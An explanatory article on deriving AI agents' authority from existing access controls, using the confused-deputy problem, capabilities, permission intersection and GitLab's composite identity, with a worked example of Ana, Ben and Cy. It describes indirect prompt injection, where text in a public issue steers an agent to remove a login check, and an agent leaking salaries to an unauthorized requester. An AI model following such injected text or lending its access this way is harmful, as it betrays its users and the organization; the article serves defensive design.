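# Mapping AI agents' authority onto an organization's existing access controls

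## Organizational access control and what an agent adds

Access control is the part of computer security that governs who may do what with which resource. For each of a company's systems, such as its code repositories, payroll system and cloud account, someone maintains a record of which people and programs may read, change or delete things. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to work out the steps of a task as it goes, and carries them out by calling other software. A company that uses an agent has to decide what the agent may do. It can write new rules for agents or derive the agent's limits from the records it already keeps for its staff and software.

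### Principals, permissions and accounts

Much of the vocabulary of access control dates from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines a principal as the entity to which a computer system grants authorizations, and hence "the unit of accountability". A principal can be a person or a program. A permission is a particular form of access, such as reading a file or writing to it. In the paper's airline example, a reservation clerk may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the clerk can supply, while the employee who boards a flight may also print its full passenger list. The airline might keep that list from the clerk so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management for a decision.

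Companies usually grant permissions through roles and groups rather than one at a time. A role is a named set of permissions. GitHub's *Repository roles for organizations* lists five for a code repository, in increasing order of access: "read", "triage", "write", "maintain" and "admin". Someone with "write" can push code and merge other people's proposed changes, but only an admin can delete the repository. A group is a named collection of principals, but nobody can log in as the group itself. Google Cloud's *IAM principals* (identity and access management) describes groups as a convenience for administrators, who can change access for everyone in the group at once.

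A service account belongs to an application, such as a nightly backup job, rather than to a person. According to Google Cloud's *Service accounts overview*, an application that logs in as a service account can access everything the account can. Its permissions don't narrow to fit each task, which is harmless for a backup job that does the same thing every night.

Authentication establishes who is making a request (the principal), for instance by checking a password. Authorization determines whether that principal may perform a given action on a given resource. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 works, applies this distinction to agents: proof that a request came from a particular agent does not establish that the agent may take the requested action for a particular person.

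### Ways of writing the rules, and principles for enforcing them

Role-based access control (RBAC) assigns permissions to roles and roles to people. NIST, the US standards agency, credits the formal model to a 1992 paper by Ferraiolo and Kuhn. According to *Authorization Concepts*, the documentation for the open-source authorization system OpenFGA, RBAC suits flat structures but works less well for hierarchies and ad hoc sharing.

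The *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations* (Ferraiolo, Kuhn and colleagues, 2014) defines ABAC as a method in which the system compares attributes of the subject, the object, the requested operation and sometimes the environment with a policy. A company might let anyone with the attributes "marketing" and "manager" publish marketing posts.

Relationship-based access control (ReBAC) derives permissions from how users and resources are connected. In the example from OpenFGA's *What is ReBAC?*, Alice is an editor of a document, the document is in a folder, and the folder is in a workspace. The system traces these links to determine whether Alice can read the document.

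Most companies use a mixture of access control models. Their repositories use roles, their shared drives use relationships, and their cloud provider uses IAM policies, which allow or deny actions on resources, sometimes under conditions. The models also overlap. Ibrahim and Li (2026) point out in *Overlaying Governance* that ReBAC can represent roles as groups and many attribute conditions as guards on a relationship.

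Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles are still the usual yardstick for any access control model, and two of the eight matter most for agents. Least privilege means that every program and every user should run with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an accident or error and leaves fewer programs to audit when a privilege is misused. Complete mediation means that "every access to every object must be checked for authority". Saltzer and Schroeder note that this requires a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request. They were also wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed in the meantime. They offered all eight principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that breaks one deserves a careful second look.

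### What an agent adds

An administrator can work out a conventional program's permissions by reading its code, which contains the steps it will follow. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) identifies workflow as a main difference between traditional software, whose programmers largely fix it beforehand, and agents, which can choose it according to the task and whatever they read along the way.

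This makes least privilege hard even to state. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records and send it to a named recipient. It can process the records locally or pass them to a hosted service. Either method produces the report, but using the hosted service discloses the records to it, and somebody ought to have approved that disclosure. The administrator grants privileges before the plan exists, but the smallest sufficient set depends on that plan. Complete mediation also gets harder, because one step by an agent can set off effects in several tools and services. Zhou and Zhang note that permission to read a document need not include permission to send it on.

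The steps an agent can take also change over time. Agents act through tools, which are functions that search a drive, edit a file or send an email, and many of these tools now connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST concept paper (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), describes MCP as a consistent way for models and agents to discover and use external tools, data sources and services. MCP relies on OAuth to delegate rights, an older standard that lets a user give an application limited access without giving it a password. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. They warn that an agent's access can drift. For example, an agent approved to read a calendar may later gain an email tool,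 which expands its reach even though nobody has deployed new code.

The text an agent reads can also misdirect it. A language model receives both its user's instructions and the contents of a web page as text, and it does not reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this by putting instructions in material the agent reads, which the agent then follows as if its user had written them. Kim and colleagues distinguish a direct form, in which the attacker controls part of the agent's input and adds instructions there, from an indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in a document or web page that the agent will later retrieve. An indirect attacker needs neither an account nor contact with the agent. Attackers have already used prompt injection to access private GitHub repositories.

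Authentication doesn't help here because the resulting request comes from the real agent under its real account, which may well have the necessary permission. Surapani and colleagues conclude that a model's output should be an input to the authorization decision, never the decision itself, so the check has to happen in a component outside the model, called an enforcement point.

An agent also separates the person asking from the program acting. The requester (the person whose request started the task), the model that picks the action, the software that holds the credentials and the service that receives the call can be four different things. Web applications have long made a similar separation by querying databases under their own accounts. But in those applications, a programmer wrote the code that decides which user can see which rows, and a colleague could review it. With an agent, a language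 model chooses the call, and a payroll system may receive it from a service account with nothing that ties it to a person.

### The case for reusing existing permissions

Ibrahim and Li, two researchers at Huawei, set out six requirements for authorizing agents. The last, RQ6, is "fine-grained reuse of existing access rules". They argue that agents can trigger too wide a range of actions for anyone to list all the permitted ones in advance, but companies already have policies about who may access which resources. It is therefore more realistic to use those policies to limit the resources an agent can reach than to write a new list of allowed operations. For example, an employee's assistant could inherit the employee's rights to documents, so nobody would have to program the organization's document policy again.

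The argument is strongest for reading. If Ana may not open a folder, an agent working for her should not open it either, whatever sequence of steps it devises. The argument is weaker for writing, because the same permission to change a repository covers both fixing a typo and deleting the test suite, and a limit on which resources the agent can access does not distinguish between them.

Upkeep is another reason to reuse the existing rules, which people already maintain. When someone changes teams, an administrator edits a group, and the person's access changes accordingly. A parallel set of rules for agents would need the same edit on the same day, and eventually somebody would forget to make it. This argument gets some support from Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, which holds that a user who has to translate protection needs into a radically different specification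 language will make errors. Ibrahim and Li back their design with formal proofs and running-time benchmarks on synthetic models, so the savings in administrative effort are plausible but unmeasured.

NIST is leaning toward the same approach. In its February 2026 concept paper, it proposes a project to apply existing identity standards to agents, starting inside enterprises, where an organization has more control over the agents and the systems they reach. NIST also asks the public how to establish least privilege for an agent "when its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed". That question is still open. In November 2026, NIST offered a summary of the comments received and invited more on the project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for super intelligence, is the page's term for AI).

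### The case against: rules written for people

Permission records provide only part of an organization's protection. Saltzer and Schroeder note that "contracts, ignorance, or barbed wire fences" may also supply part of it. An employee with read access to ten thousand documents might open a few dozen and not know that most of the others exist. She could also lose her job for passing one to a competitor. An agent with the same access can search all ten thousand in one afternoon, and has no job to lose. The same permissions therefore protect less when an agent holds them, because the organization was also relying on the employee's ignorance and her employment contract.

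Roles, too, can grant more access than a task needs. On GitHub, the "write" role also lets its holder delete other people's comments, publish releases and replace the secrets that automated jobs use. These permissions suit a colleague whom the team trusts to leave most of them unused, but they are far more than an agent needs to fix a typo.

Microsoft objects for different reasons and recommends against giving agents either of the two usual kinds of account. User accounts assume that a human signs in. When an agent uses one, access policies built for people do not apply correctly, suspicious logins are harder to detect, and routine reviews can remove the agent's access by mistake. Service principals, Microsoft's counterpart of service accounts, suit static and deterministic workloads. They require no human sponsor, and their audit entries do not identify the actor as an agent. Microsoft sells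 the alternative, a special identity for agents, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But Google Cloud has reached a similar one. It lists agent identities as a separate type of principal and describes them as more secure for this purpose than service accounts.

These objections concern how an agent logs in, and they mostly don't apply to the permission records. An administrator on Google Cloud can name an agent identity in the same kinds of allow and deny policies that cover employees. Ibrahim and Li's first requirement is that agents have a distinct identity and do not impersonate users, and their RQ6 then has those agents draw on existing access rules. A separate identity does not fix permissions that are too broad to begin with, so the objection about the ten thousand documents still applies.

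### Ana, Ben and Cy

A small example will help compare designs. A company keeps its product in a public repository called web-app and its salary data in a folder called payroll. Ana, the team lead, may write and merge in web-app and read payroll. Ben, a developer, may write in web-app but may not merge there or read payroll. Cy does not work for the company but, like anyone on the internet, can open public issues, which are bug reports or feature requests. The company also runs an agent that fixes bugs for the developers and answers Ana's questions about salary costs, so its service account may write in web-app and read payroll.

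| Principal | Open issues in web-app | Write in web-app | Merge in web-app | Read payroll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Ben | yes | yes | no | no |
| Cy | yes | no | no | no |
| Agent's service account | yes | yes | no | yes |

GitHub's "write" role includes merging by default, so the company has added a protection rule that lets only Ana merge into the main branch, the official version of the code. Ben and the agent can prepare changes on other branches and propose them.

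Every entry in the table has a good reason behind it, but the agent can still use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. If Ben asks the agent what his colleagues earn, the request succeeds because the agent's service account may read the payroll folder, although nobody ever gave Ben that permission. If Cy opens an issue and the agent takes its text for an instruction, the agent can make changes in web-app that Cy has no permission to make. The agent's own authority can also grow. GitHub's "write" role covers editing the automated jobs that run on a repository, and if one of those jobs runs with broader permissions than the agent has, the agent can use it to exercise permissions that don't appear in the agent's row.

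## The confused deputy: borrowed authority in programs and agents

A compiler once made much the same mistake as the agent that tells Ben his colleagues' salaries. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses its own or its user's authority for a party who lacks that authority. The name comes from Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which describes the compiler incident. Hardy calls the story "nearly true" and says it happened about eleven years earlier at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

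### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can execute, in a directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which features of the programming language people used, and stored them in the file (SYSX)STAT. To allow this, the staff gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in SYSX.

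Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory, in a file called (SYSX)BILL. One customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the file for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system with a request to open the file for writing. The operating system opened it because the compiler had a license for SYSX. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

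Each permission here was reasonable on its own, because customers needed to choose where their output went and the compiler needed to write its statistics. Hardy considers several checks the compiler might have made and rejects them all. It could not refuse every file in another directory, because customers had good reasons to name such files. It could not refuse everything in SYSX, because some people had legitimate access to that directory and the name SYSX did not exist when the programmer wrote the code. Refusing only BILL would have left other sensitive files exposed, and someone would have had to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. Limiting the compiler's license to the statistics file would have protected the billing records, but a customer could still have named STAT and destroyed the statistics.

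The output code was correct when its author wrote it, but it became wrong when someone granted the license, even though the code itself hadn't changed. The company in the worked example did the same thing when it let the agent's service account read payroll so that the agent could answer Ana. From that day, Ben could reach the payroll folder through any channel he could use to question the agent.

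According to Hardy, the compiler drew its authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license, and could not tell the operating system which one to use for each file. Its developer meant it to use the license for statistics and the customer's authority for debugging output. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, so a request to open BILL under the customer's authority would correctly fail. But the repair did not generalize, because some of Tymshare's programs needed more than two authorities and the system also had kinds of authority that did not concern files.

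### Ambient authority and capabilities

*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) uses the term "ambient authority" for authority that a program exercises without selecting it. The paper compares this to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for any visitor who is allowed through. Unix file permissions work this way. A program names a file, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the account the program runs under. The agent's service account gives it the same kind of authority over payroll, since the agent only has to name the folder.

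The alternative is a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and carries the right to use it. In Hardy's solution, the compiler holds a capability for the statistics file, and the customer supplies another for the debugging output. The compiler writes to each file through its capability and never handles a file name. A customer who may not write to BILL has no capability for it to supply. Each capability specifies both the file and the authority used to write to it, so the operating system doesn't have to infer which authority to apply.

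Miller and colleagues separate two properties that this solution combines. One is the absence of ambient authority, which means that a program must select the authority it uses. The other, which they call "no designation without authority", means that nobody can refer to a resource without also conveying the right to use it. Removing ambient authority makes a safe deputy possible but does not guarantee one. For example, a compiler that held one key for billing and accepted another from the customer for debugging would be safe as long as it used each key only for its intended purpose. If it tried every key until one worked, it would be as vulnerable as the original compiler. An agent that responds to a refused request by trying its other credentials makes the same mistake.

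### Can access control lists avoid the fault?

An access control list is stored with a resource and records which principals may do what with it. The payroll column in the table of Ana, Ben and Cy's permissions is one example. Miller and colleagues argue that no system of such lists can ensure "no designation without authority". The lists identify principals, so a program needs something else, such as a file name, to refer to the resource, and anyone can pass on a file name. *ACLs don't*, a 2009 paper, claims more broadly that access lists cannot produce correct decisions when more than two principals are involved, because the necessary information is lost as messages pass between them. Ben's name, for example, is lost before his request reaches the payroll system.

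Jerry Leichter disputed the comparison on a cryptography mailing list in 2015. He praised *Capability Myths Demolished* but called it in effect a polemic that allowed extensions to capabilities without considering that access lists could be extended too. He recalled that the VMS operating system merged several lists when it checked a request, so a list attached to the running program could take effect. Bill Frantz (2015) replied that the paper used no extensions, since capability systems of the kind it describes date from the 1970s. This defends the paper's account of capabilities but doesn't show that access lists must remain in their simplest form.

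Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* (2016) formalized the problem using a small programming language with two alternative sets of rules. Under the access control rules, the system checks the running program's authority at every write. Under the capability rules, a program can never obtain a write reference to something it may not write to. The paper defines a program as free of confused deputy attacks if, for each resource the attacker wants to change, either the attacker cannot influence what ends up in it or the attacker could have written the same content directly.

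The capability rules stop Hardy's attack, which the access control rules do not, but they fail when the deputy already holds the reference and the attacker influences only what it writes. In one of the paper's examples, the attacker can write to one location but not another, and a trusted program copies a value from the first to the second. The attacker never passes a reference to the program, so the capability rules don't block the copy. Rajani and colleagues prove that capabilities would prevent every attack if trusted programs never held sensitive references, but they concede that this restriction makes the language useless for almost all practical purposes.

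Rajani and colleagues then describe provenance tracking, which stops every confused deputy attack in their language. It labels each value according to the least trusted party that could have influenced it, and the system refuses to write a value with a low label to a sensitive resource. This also blocks some harmless programs. They built provenance tracking on top of the access control rules, not the capability rules.

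The claim that access lists cannot avoid the fault is therefore true when they check only which program is calling, but not when they also use information about who asked or whose data shaped the request. A company can protect payroll from Ben without replacing its permission records with capabilities, but it must pass Ben's name to the system that does the check.

### The formal condition for agents

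Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, state the fault as a condition on permissions. Let R be the set of permitted pairs, so that (Ana, payroll) is in R if Ana may access the payroll folder. When an agent accesses a target during a task, it is a confused deputy if

(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where the user is the authenticated person who initiated the task. Their example is a user who asks for all employee salaries without having access to the HR database, and an agent that has access and answers.

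Ben's question about his colleagues' salaries meets both halves of the condition. Nobody has hidden any instructions, and the language model has interpreted the question correctly. A more capable model would not reliably fix this, because Ben's question doesn't show what he is allowed to read. The system lacks a check of Ben's own permission before the agent opens the folder. One way to build in this check is to limit the agent to the permissions shared by everyone in the chain it acts for, as *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) does.

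*Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) offers a similar definition with two additions. It treats a privilege as an object paired with a right, so reading and writing the same object are separate privileges, and it requires that the deputy act because of the user's request. The first addition matters in the web-app repository, where Ben may write but not merge. If R recorded only that Ben has access to the repository, the condition would miss an agent that merged a change for him.

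Both definitions also catch behavior that nobody would call a fault. Whenever a customer ran Hardy's compiler, it used its own permission to write to the statistics file, which the customer had no right to do. The company might also want its agent to tell Ben the average salary across all staff, although he may not read the folder from which the agent calculates it. The formal condition can be used to find the cases that need attention, but someone at the company has to decide which of them the company intends. Rajani and colleagues handle this with what they call endorsement, in which a programmer marks the parts of a program that may act on an outsider's influence. In their version of the compiler, a customer's source code can affect the billing file only through an endorsed step that calculates the bill.

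### When the requester does have the right

Suppose Ana asks the agent to fix a bug that Cy reported in a public issue. The issue also contains text that the agent takes for an instruction, so it also removes a login check from the code on its branch. Ana started a legitimate task. She may write in web-app, so the pair (Ana, web-app) is in R and the formal condition is not met. A system that checked the requester's permission at every step would allow this change. It would also have let the agent open payroll, because Ana may read it.

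| | Hardy's compiler | Ben asks for salaries | Cy's text steers Ana's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who started the task | a customer | Ben | Ana |
| Who chose the target | the customer | Ben | Cy, through the issue |
| Does the requester have the right? | no | no | yes |
| Does the program have the right? | yes | yes | yes |
| Is the formal condition met? | yes | yes | no |

Siu and colleagues classify cases like Ana's as indirect prompt injection and give them a separate condition. The agent must have followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source, and the resulting action must not serve the user's task. They added the second requirement because agents often have to follow instructions from outside sources. A recipe on a website may tell a cooking agent to bake at 350°F, and Cy's issue may explain which button to press to reproduce the bug.

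Permission records can't show whether this condition holds. The enforcement point would have to identify which text caused the action, which Siu and colleagues call an open problem in interpretability, the study of how models work internally. It would also have to determine whether removing a login check helps fix the bug. Approximate checks exist but make mistakes. On AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark of injection attacks, two defenses that check whether inputs or tool calls fit the task reduced successful attacks by 86% and 88%. The first also reduced the agent's success at ordinary work from 69.0% to 41.5%.

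The framework is less clear about instructions that do serve the task. Siu and colleagues describe a recipe page that tells an agent which payment method to use when it orders ingredients. They count this as a violation because only the user should choose the payment method. But their combined test for a secure action accepts instructions from unauthenticated sources whenever the action serves the task. The test also requires every action to serve the task, so the clause about sources can never change the result. Cy could exploit the same gap by suggesting a change that fixes the bug but also weakens the login check.

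Whether Ana's case is a confused deputy depends partly on the definition. Surapani and colleagues use the term for such cases, describing prompt injection as a variant in which untrusted content borrows the user's authority. The disagreement is over who counts as the requester. If opening an issue counts as sending the agent a request, then Cy is the requester, and the definition in *Proof-of-Continuity* fits because Cy isn't allowed to write in web-app, the agent is, and Cy's text caused the change. But the company's systems record Ana as the requester because she started the task, so a check of the requester's permissions looks up Ana's instead of Cy's.

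Ana's case also resembles the Trojan horse, which Hardy calls the companion problem. A customer who ran the compiler lent it all his authority, and a malicious compiler could have used it against him. Ana lends her authority to an agent that isn't malicious, but Cy's text can make it act as if it were.

### How an agent differs from a compiler

Hardy's customer controlled only the name of the file, and the compiler would only write debugging output to it. The text an agent reads, by contrast, can influence which tool the agent uses, which resource it acts on, what it writes there and what it does next.

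The compiler's author also knew which authority each write was supposed to use, and could specify it in the code once Tymshare had added its system call. An agent's code has no line for answering a question about salaries where a developer could do the same, because the model picks the call at run time. The software around the model can still attach the requester's name to every call, which is enough to handle Ben's case.

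The compiler never mistook a file name for a command, but the model can mistake Cy's text for an instruction, so dealing with Cy is not enough. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (2025), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes the NCSC author, David C, as advising developers to reduce the risk and its impact rather than hope for a complete fix. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, he adds, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs".

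The traditional fix for a confused deputy is to make it act on the requester's authority. This works for Ben's request just as it did for the compiler, as long as software outside the model enforces it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, was therefore too sweeping when it summarized the NCSC's position as meaning that the traditional fixes don't apply to language models.

### Whether capabilities help when text can steer the choice

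In a July 2026 mailing-list thread titled *Confused deputy*, Alan Karp asked whether anyone had proved that a capability system cannot contain a confused deputy. William Leslie replied that such a system can contain one, since a deputy could put its capabilities in a map and let the client choose one. Mark Miller, who co-wrote *Capability Myths Demolished*, explained that the paper's argument covers only deputies that refer to resources only by capabilities. He called this a "severe restriction" that many normal deputies don't satisfy, though he thought most of them were safe anyway.

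An agent resembles Leslie's map. It has a list of tools described in plain language, and it picks among them according to the text it reads. Cy's text can therefore affect the choice even if every tool is a proper capability. *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) argues that capabilities solve the classical problem of a single call, but that a program with many steps may hold several unrelated authorities at once. The company's agent, for example, can both edit web-app and read payroll.

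Capabilities still limit what Cy can achieve, because no text can create a capability that the agent doesn't have. For Ana's bug fix, software outside the model could give the agent one capability to read the issue and another to write to a new branch. The agent then couldn't reach payroll, whatever the issue contained. The software has to fix this set before the agent reads the issue, because if the agent could obtain more capabilities on its own judgment, the issue's text could persuade it to do so. But as Zhou and Zhang's example of the report showed, the smallest sufficient set depends on a plan that doesn't exist yet. If the bug turns out to originate in a second repository, the agent will have to stop and ask for access.

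Capabilities don't protect the branch itself either. The agent can't fix the bug without permission to write there, and Cy can influence what it writes. The agent is like the copying program that Rajani and colleagues describe, and the issue is the location that the attacker can write to. Siu and colleagues likewise conclude that defenses that separate privileges cannot tell an authorized use of a permission from an unauthorized one at the same privilege level.

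Provenance could supply some of the missing information. Surapani and colleagues recommend that the authorization decision draw on two graphs, one showing who delegated authority to whom and the other showing where the content behind the proposed action came from. *DelegateGuard* (2026) likewise treats labels and capabilities as complementary, since labels restrict the movement of data and capabilities add limits on who may use an authority, for what purpose and with which destinations. In Ana's case, however, a strict provenance rule against writing anything Cy had influenced would block the bug fix along with the sabotage, because Cy's report influenced the whole fix.

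Someone therefore has to endorse the result. In web-app, the company's merge rule already provides for this. The agent's branch remains a proposal until Ana merges it, and she can notice the missing login check when she reviews the code. Payroll has no equivalent safeguard, because Ana's review comes too late once the agent has posted a salary in a public issue. This is a good reason to keep the payroll capability out of bug-fixing tasks.

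## Whose permissions apply: the user's, the agent's, or only those they share

A company that uses its existing access records to control what an agent may do must still choose whose permissions to check. When Ben gives the agent a task, the system can check Ben's permissions, the agent's, or both. Let P(u) be the set of actions the requester u may take, and P(a) the set the agent's own account a may take.

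Under impersonation, the agent runs under the requester's identity, so its effective permissions are P(u). An agent that runs as itself has P(a), whoever is asking. Under the intersection rule, the system allows an action only if both the requester and the agent may perform it, which leaves P(u) ∩ P(a). The company can cut this down further to a task scope S, the set of actions that the current task needs:

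effective permissions = P(u) ∩ P(a) ∩ S

### Ana and Ben under each design

In the worked example, the sets are:

P(Ana) = {open issues, write, merge, read payroll}

P(Ben) = {open issues, write}

P(a) = {open issues, write, read payroll}

For a bug fix, S might contain only "write", since anyone can read a public repository and its issues.

| Design | Agent working for Ana | Agent working for Ben | Ben's salary question |
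|---|---|---|---|
| Runs as the user, P(u) | open issues, write, merge, read payroll | open issues, write | refused |
| Runs as itself, P(a) | open issues, write, read payroll | open issues, write, read payroll | answered |
| Intersection, P(u) ∩ P(a) | open issues, write, read payroll | open issues, write | refused |
| Intersection with a bug-fix scope | write | write | refused |

The agent answers Ben's question only when it runs with its own permissions. Impersonation, which gives the agent the user's permissions, and the intersection rule, which limits it to permissions that both hold, prevent any access that would meet Siu and colleagues' condition for a confused deputy.

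For Ben, those two designs produce the same set of permissions, because the agent may do everything Ben may. They differ for Ana, who may merge. An agent that runs as Ana can merge its own work into the main branch without the review in which she might have noticed the missing login check, and the log would show that Ana merged it. So although impersonation solves the problem of Ben, it makes the problem of Cy worse.

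None of the designs detects that Cy's text has steered the agent, but the column for Ana shows what the agent could then reach. Only the bug-fix scope keeps the agent away from payroll and public issues, though Cy can still influence what the agent writes on its branch.

Checking both parties also matters because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a user may request something the company's policy prohibits, and a company may give an agent tools that some of its users have no right to use. Either party may therefore have permissions the other lacks, and allowing only the permissions they share excludes these.

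The result is only an upper limit. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, separates the most an agent could legitimately do from what it may do at a given moment. A valid credential establishes only the maximum. If Ana loses access to payroll halfway through a task, the agent should lose it too, so the system has to check her permissions again at each action.

### Where the task scope takes effect

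*The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) compared telling a model to stay within its task with enforcing that limit through a check outside the model. In the experiments, text injected into web pages led browser-operating agents to approve access grants their tasks had never named. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 4.5, an older small model from Anthropic, that only the user's task can authorize a grant, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. When the service itself enforced this rule by comparing each request with the task, none of 70 attacks succeeded, even though the agent sent the request every time. The check also allowed the action in every control run where the task did name it.

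This is good evidence for putting S at an enforcement point, although the experiment suited the method. Its tasks made it possible to specify in advance which application should get access to which account. Ana can't specify in advance which lines of code will fix a bug, but she can name the repository and perhaps the branch. S therefore limits where the agent writes, and she reviews the code itself.

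### "Speaks for"

The theory behind these designs is older than language models. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) sets out a logic of principals and the statements they make. In its central relation, A "speaks for" B if the system may treat every statement by A as a statement by B. For example, a terminal speaks for the person logged in at it. An agent that impersonates Ana likewise speaks for her, so whatever it requests counts as her request, including anything it picked up from Cy.

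Lampson and colleagues also describe ways to hand over less authority. A principal can adopt a role, such as "Ana as reader", which has less authority than Ana herself. One principal can also act for another, written "B for A". This requires A to delegate and B to accept, because both contribute to the requests that follow. An access control list can then name "the agent for Ana" separately from Ana. The delegation expires after perhaps 30 minutes unless she renews it.

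In this logic, a joint request by Ben and the agent pools their permissions, giving at least P(u) ∪ P(a), so it cannot express the intersection rule. If Ben and the agent jointly request payroll, it follows that the agent requests payroll, and the agent is allowed to open that folder. A joint request is useful for a file that requires two signatures.

The intersection comes from another operator, called quoting. The agent's request takes the form

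agent says (Ben says (open payroll))

The folder's access controls rely on the agent to identify who is asking, so they treat the request as Ben's. They then deny it because Ben isn't authorized to access payroll. If Ana's name is in the inner position instead, both steps succeed.

Lampson and colleagues add that a quotation doesn't prove that the other party said anything, because the one quoting "could be mistaken or lying". If an agent mistakes the text of Cy's issue for part of Ana's request, it misquotes her, and the check passes because the system trusts both the agent and Ana.

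### Java stack inspection

Web browsers that ran Java in the 1990s used a version of the intersection rule. A browser ran small programs from strangers alongside its own trusted code, and a stranger's program could call the trusted code to open a file. *Understanding Java Stack Inspection* (Wallach and Felten, 1998) explains how vendors dealt with this.

When one procedure calls another, the computer keeps a record, called a frame, of each procedure that is still waiting for a result. The frames form a stack. Java labels every frame with the principal responsible for its code. Before a dangerous operation, the system searches the stack from the newest frame to the oldest and refuses if it finds a principal that may not use the resource. For callers 1 to k, the permissions that survive this search are

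P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(k)

The stranger's program gains nothing by asking trusted code to open the file, because its own frame is still on the stack.

Wallach and Felten translated this search into a logic that Lampson and Abadi had helped develop. A request becomes a chain of quotations and succeeds only if every principal in the chain may use the resource. They proved that their procedure matches Java's search and grants only access that the logic supports. They believed, but had not proved, that it grants all such access.

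As an exception, Java also lets trusted code mark its own frame as privileged for a particular resource. If the search reaches that frame, the system grants permission without examining older frames. The company could use something similar to let Ben learn the average salary, which the intersection rule would otherwise refuse. A programmer would write a small function that reads payroll under its own authority and returns one number. The function would have to be safe for every caller. If it let callers choose whose salaries to average, Ben could learn one person's salary by selecting only that person.

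If the search reached the end of the stack without finding either a mark or a forbidden principal, Netscape refused access, while Sun and Microsoft allowed it.

A more serious weakness of stack inspection is that a procedure's frame disappears when the procedure finishes, even if its result determines what happens next. In *Stack Inspection*, Fournet and Gordon (2001) analyzed the technique's "complex and subtle semantics" and considered stricter variants. Pistoia, Banerjee and Naumann later called the security model flawed in *Beyond Stack Inspection* and combined access control with information-flow tracking. A similar problem arises when an agent has read Cy's issue. A rule that intersects the permissions of all the callers leaves out Cy's, because Cy called nothing.

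### GitLab's composite identity

GitLab, whose platform hosts code and runs automated jobs on it, has tried more than one of these designs. *GitLab Duo Workflow* (Griffith, 2024) describes the plans for its coding agent. In the first version, working by October 2024, the agent's token belonged to the user. (A token is a temporary credential that a program presents with each request.) A fixed scope called "ai_workflows" restricted the token to certain parts of GitLab's interface, so the agent could use the user's permissions only in those parts.

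This protected payroll from Ben but left the agent without an identity of its own. GitLab's *Composite Identity for Service Accounts* states the two aims the next version had to combine: the agent's permissions should mirror those of the person who started the task, and anyone looking at the agent's work should be able to tell that a person didn't do it. GitLab (2025) announced the result in January 2025, initially for its integration with Amazon's Q Developer agent.

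Suppose the company keeps web-app and payroll as two projects on GitLab, and Ana's user number is 123. According to GitLab's *Composite Identity*, a guide for its developers, the design works as follows:

1. An administrator sets up a service account for the agent and turns on a setting that enforces composite identity.
2. When Ana starts a task, GitLab issues an OAuth token that belongs to the service account. The token's scopes include "user:123". GitLab writes the general form as user:$ID and calls it a dynamic scope, because the number depends on the requester.
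3. The agent presents this token with every request, and GitLab reads Ana's number from it.
4. GitLab checks whether the service account may access the resource and whether Ana may. It refuses the request unless both may.

If Ben starts the task, the token contains his number, and a request for payroll fails the check on his permissions. The agent also can't read a confidential issue that Ana can read but the service account can't. GitLab sets the number when it issues the token, so Ben can't change it by telling the model that he is Ana.

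According to GitLab's page for users, *Composite identity*, an agent gets the more restrictive of the user's role and the service account's role. The service account has the Developer role, so an agent working for someone with the higher Maintainer role is still a Developer. The agent can reach every project that the user can access and that someone has added the service account to, even if the user has never run the agent there. In the worked example, the agent can therefore reach payroll whenever Ana asks for a bug fix. Administrators can open every project, so when one of them starts a task, the service account's memberships alone determine which projects the agent can reach.

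The size of P(a) therefore matters a great deal. Griffith's plan gave each GitLab installation one service account. GitLab's *Agent Identity for the Duo Agent Platform* later chose separate accounts for each customer's top-level group. It lists the disadvantages of sharing one account across the installation, including that a compromise of composite identity could affect every GitLab.com user.

Griffith also outlines a third version, with scopes that vary by task. The "ai_workflows" scope gives every kind of task access to the same parts of GitLab, which he says violates least privilege. The new scopes would be the S in the formula. GitLab's user documentation still lists "ai_workflows" as one of two scopes that restrict these tokens, so for now S hardly depends on what Ana asks for.

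### Who did it, according to the logs

Because each request has two principals behind it, GitLab also needs rules for attributing the result. According to its developer guide, GitLab attributes the action to the service account if that account made the request with its token. If a person made the request and only named the service account, for instance by assigning it as a reviewer, GitLab attributes the action to the person.

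Audit events have followed the same rules since version 19.3. An event for the agent's work shows the service account as its author, with a display name of the form "bug-fixer on behalf of @ana". The details also contain Ana's user number, name and username. GitLab includes these fields when a customer streams audit events to another system.

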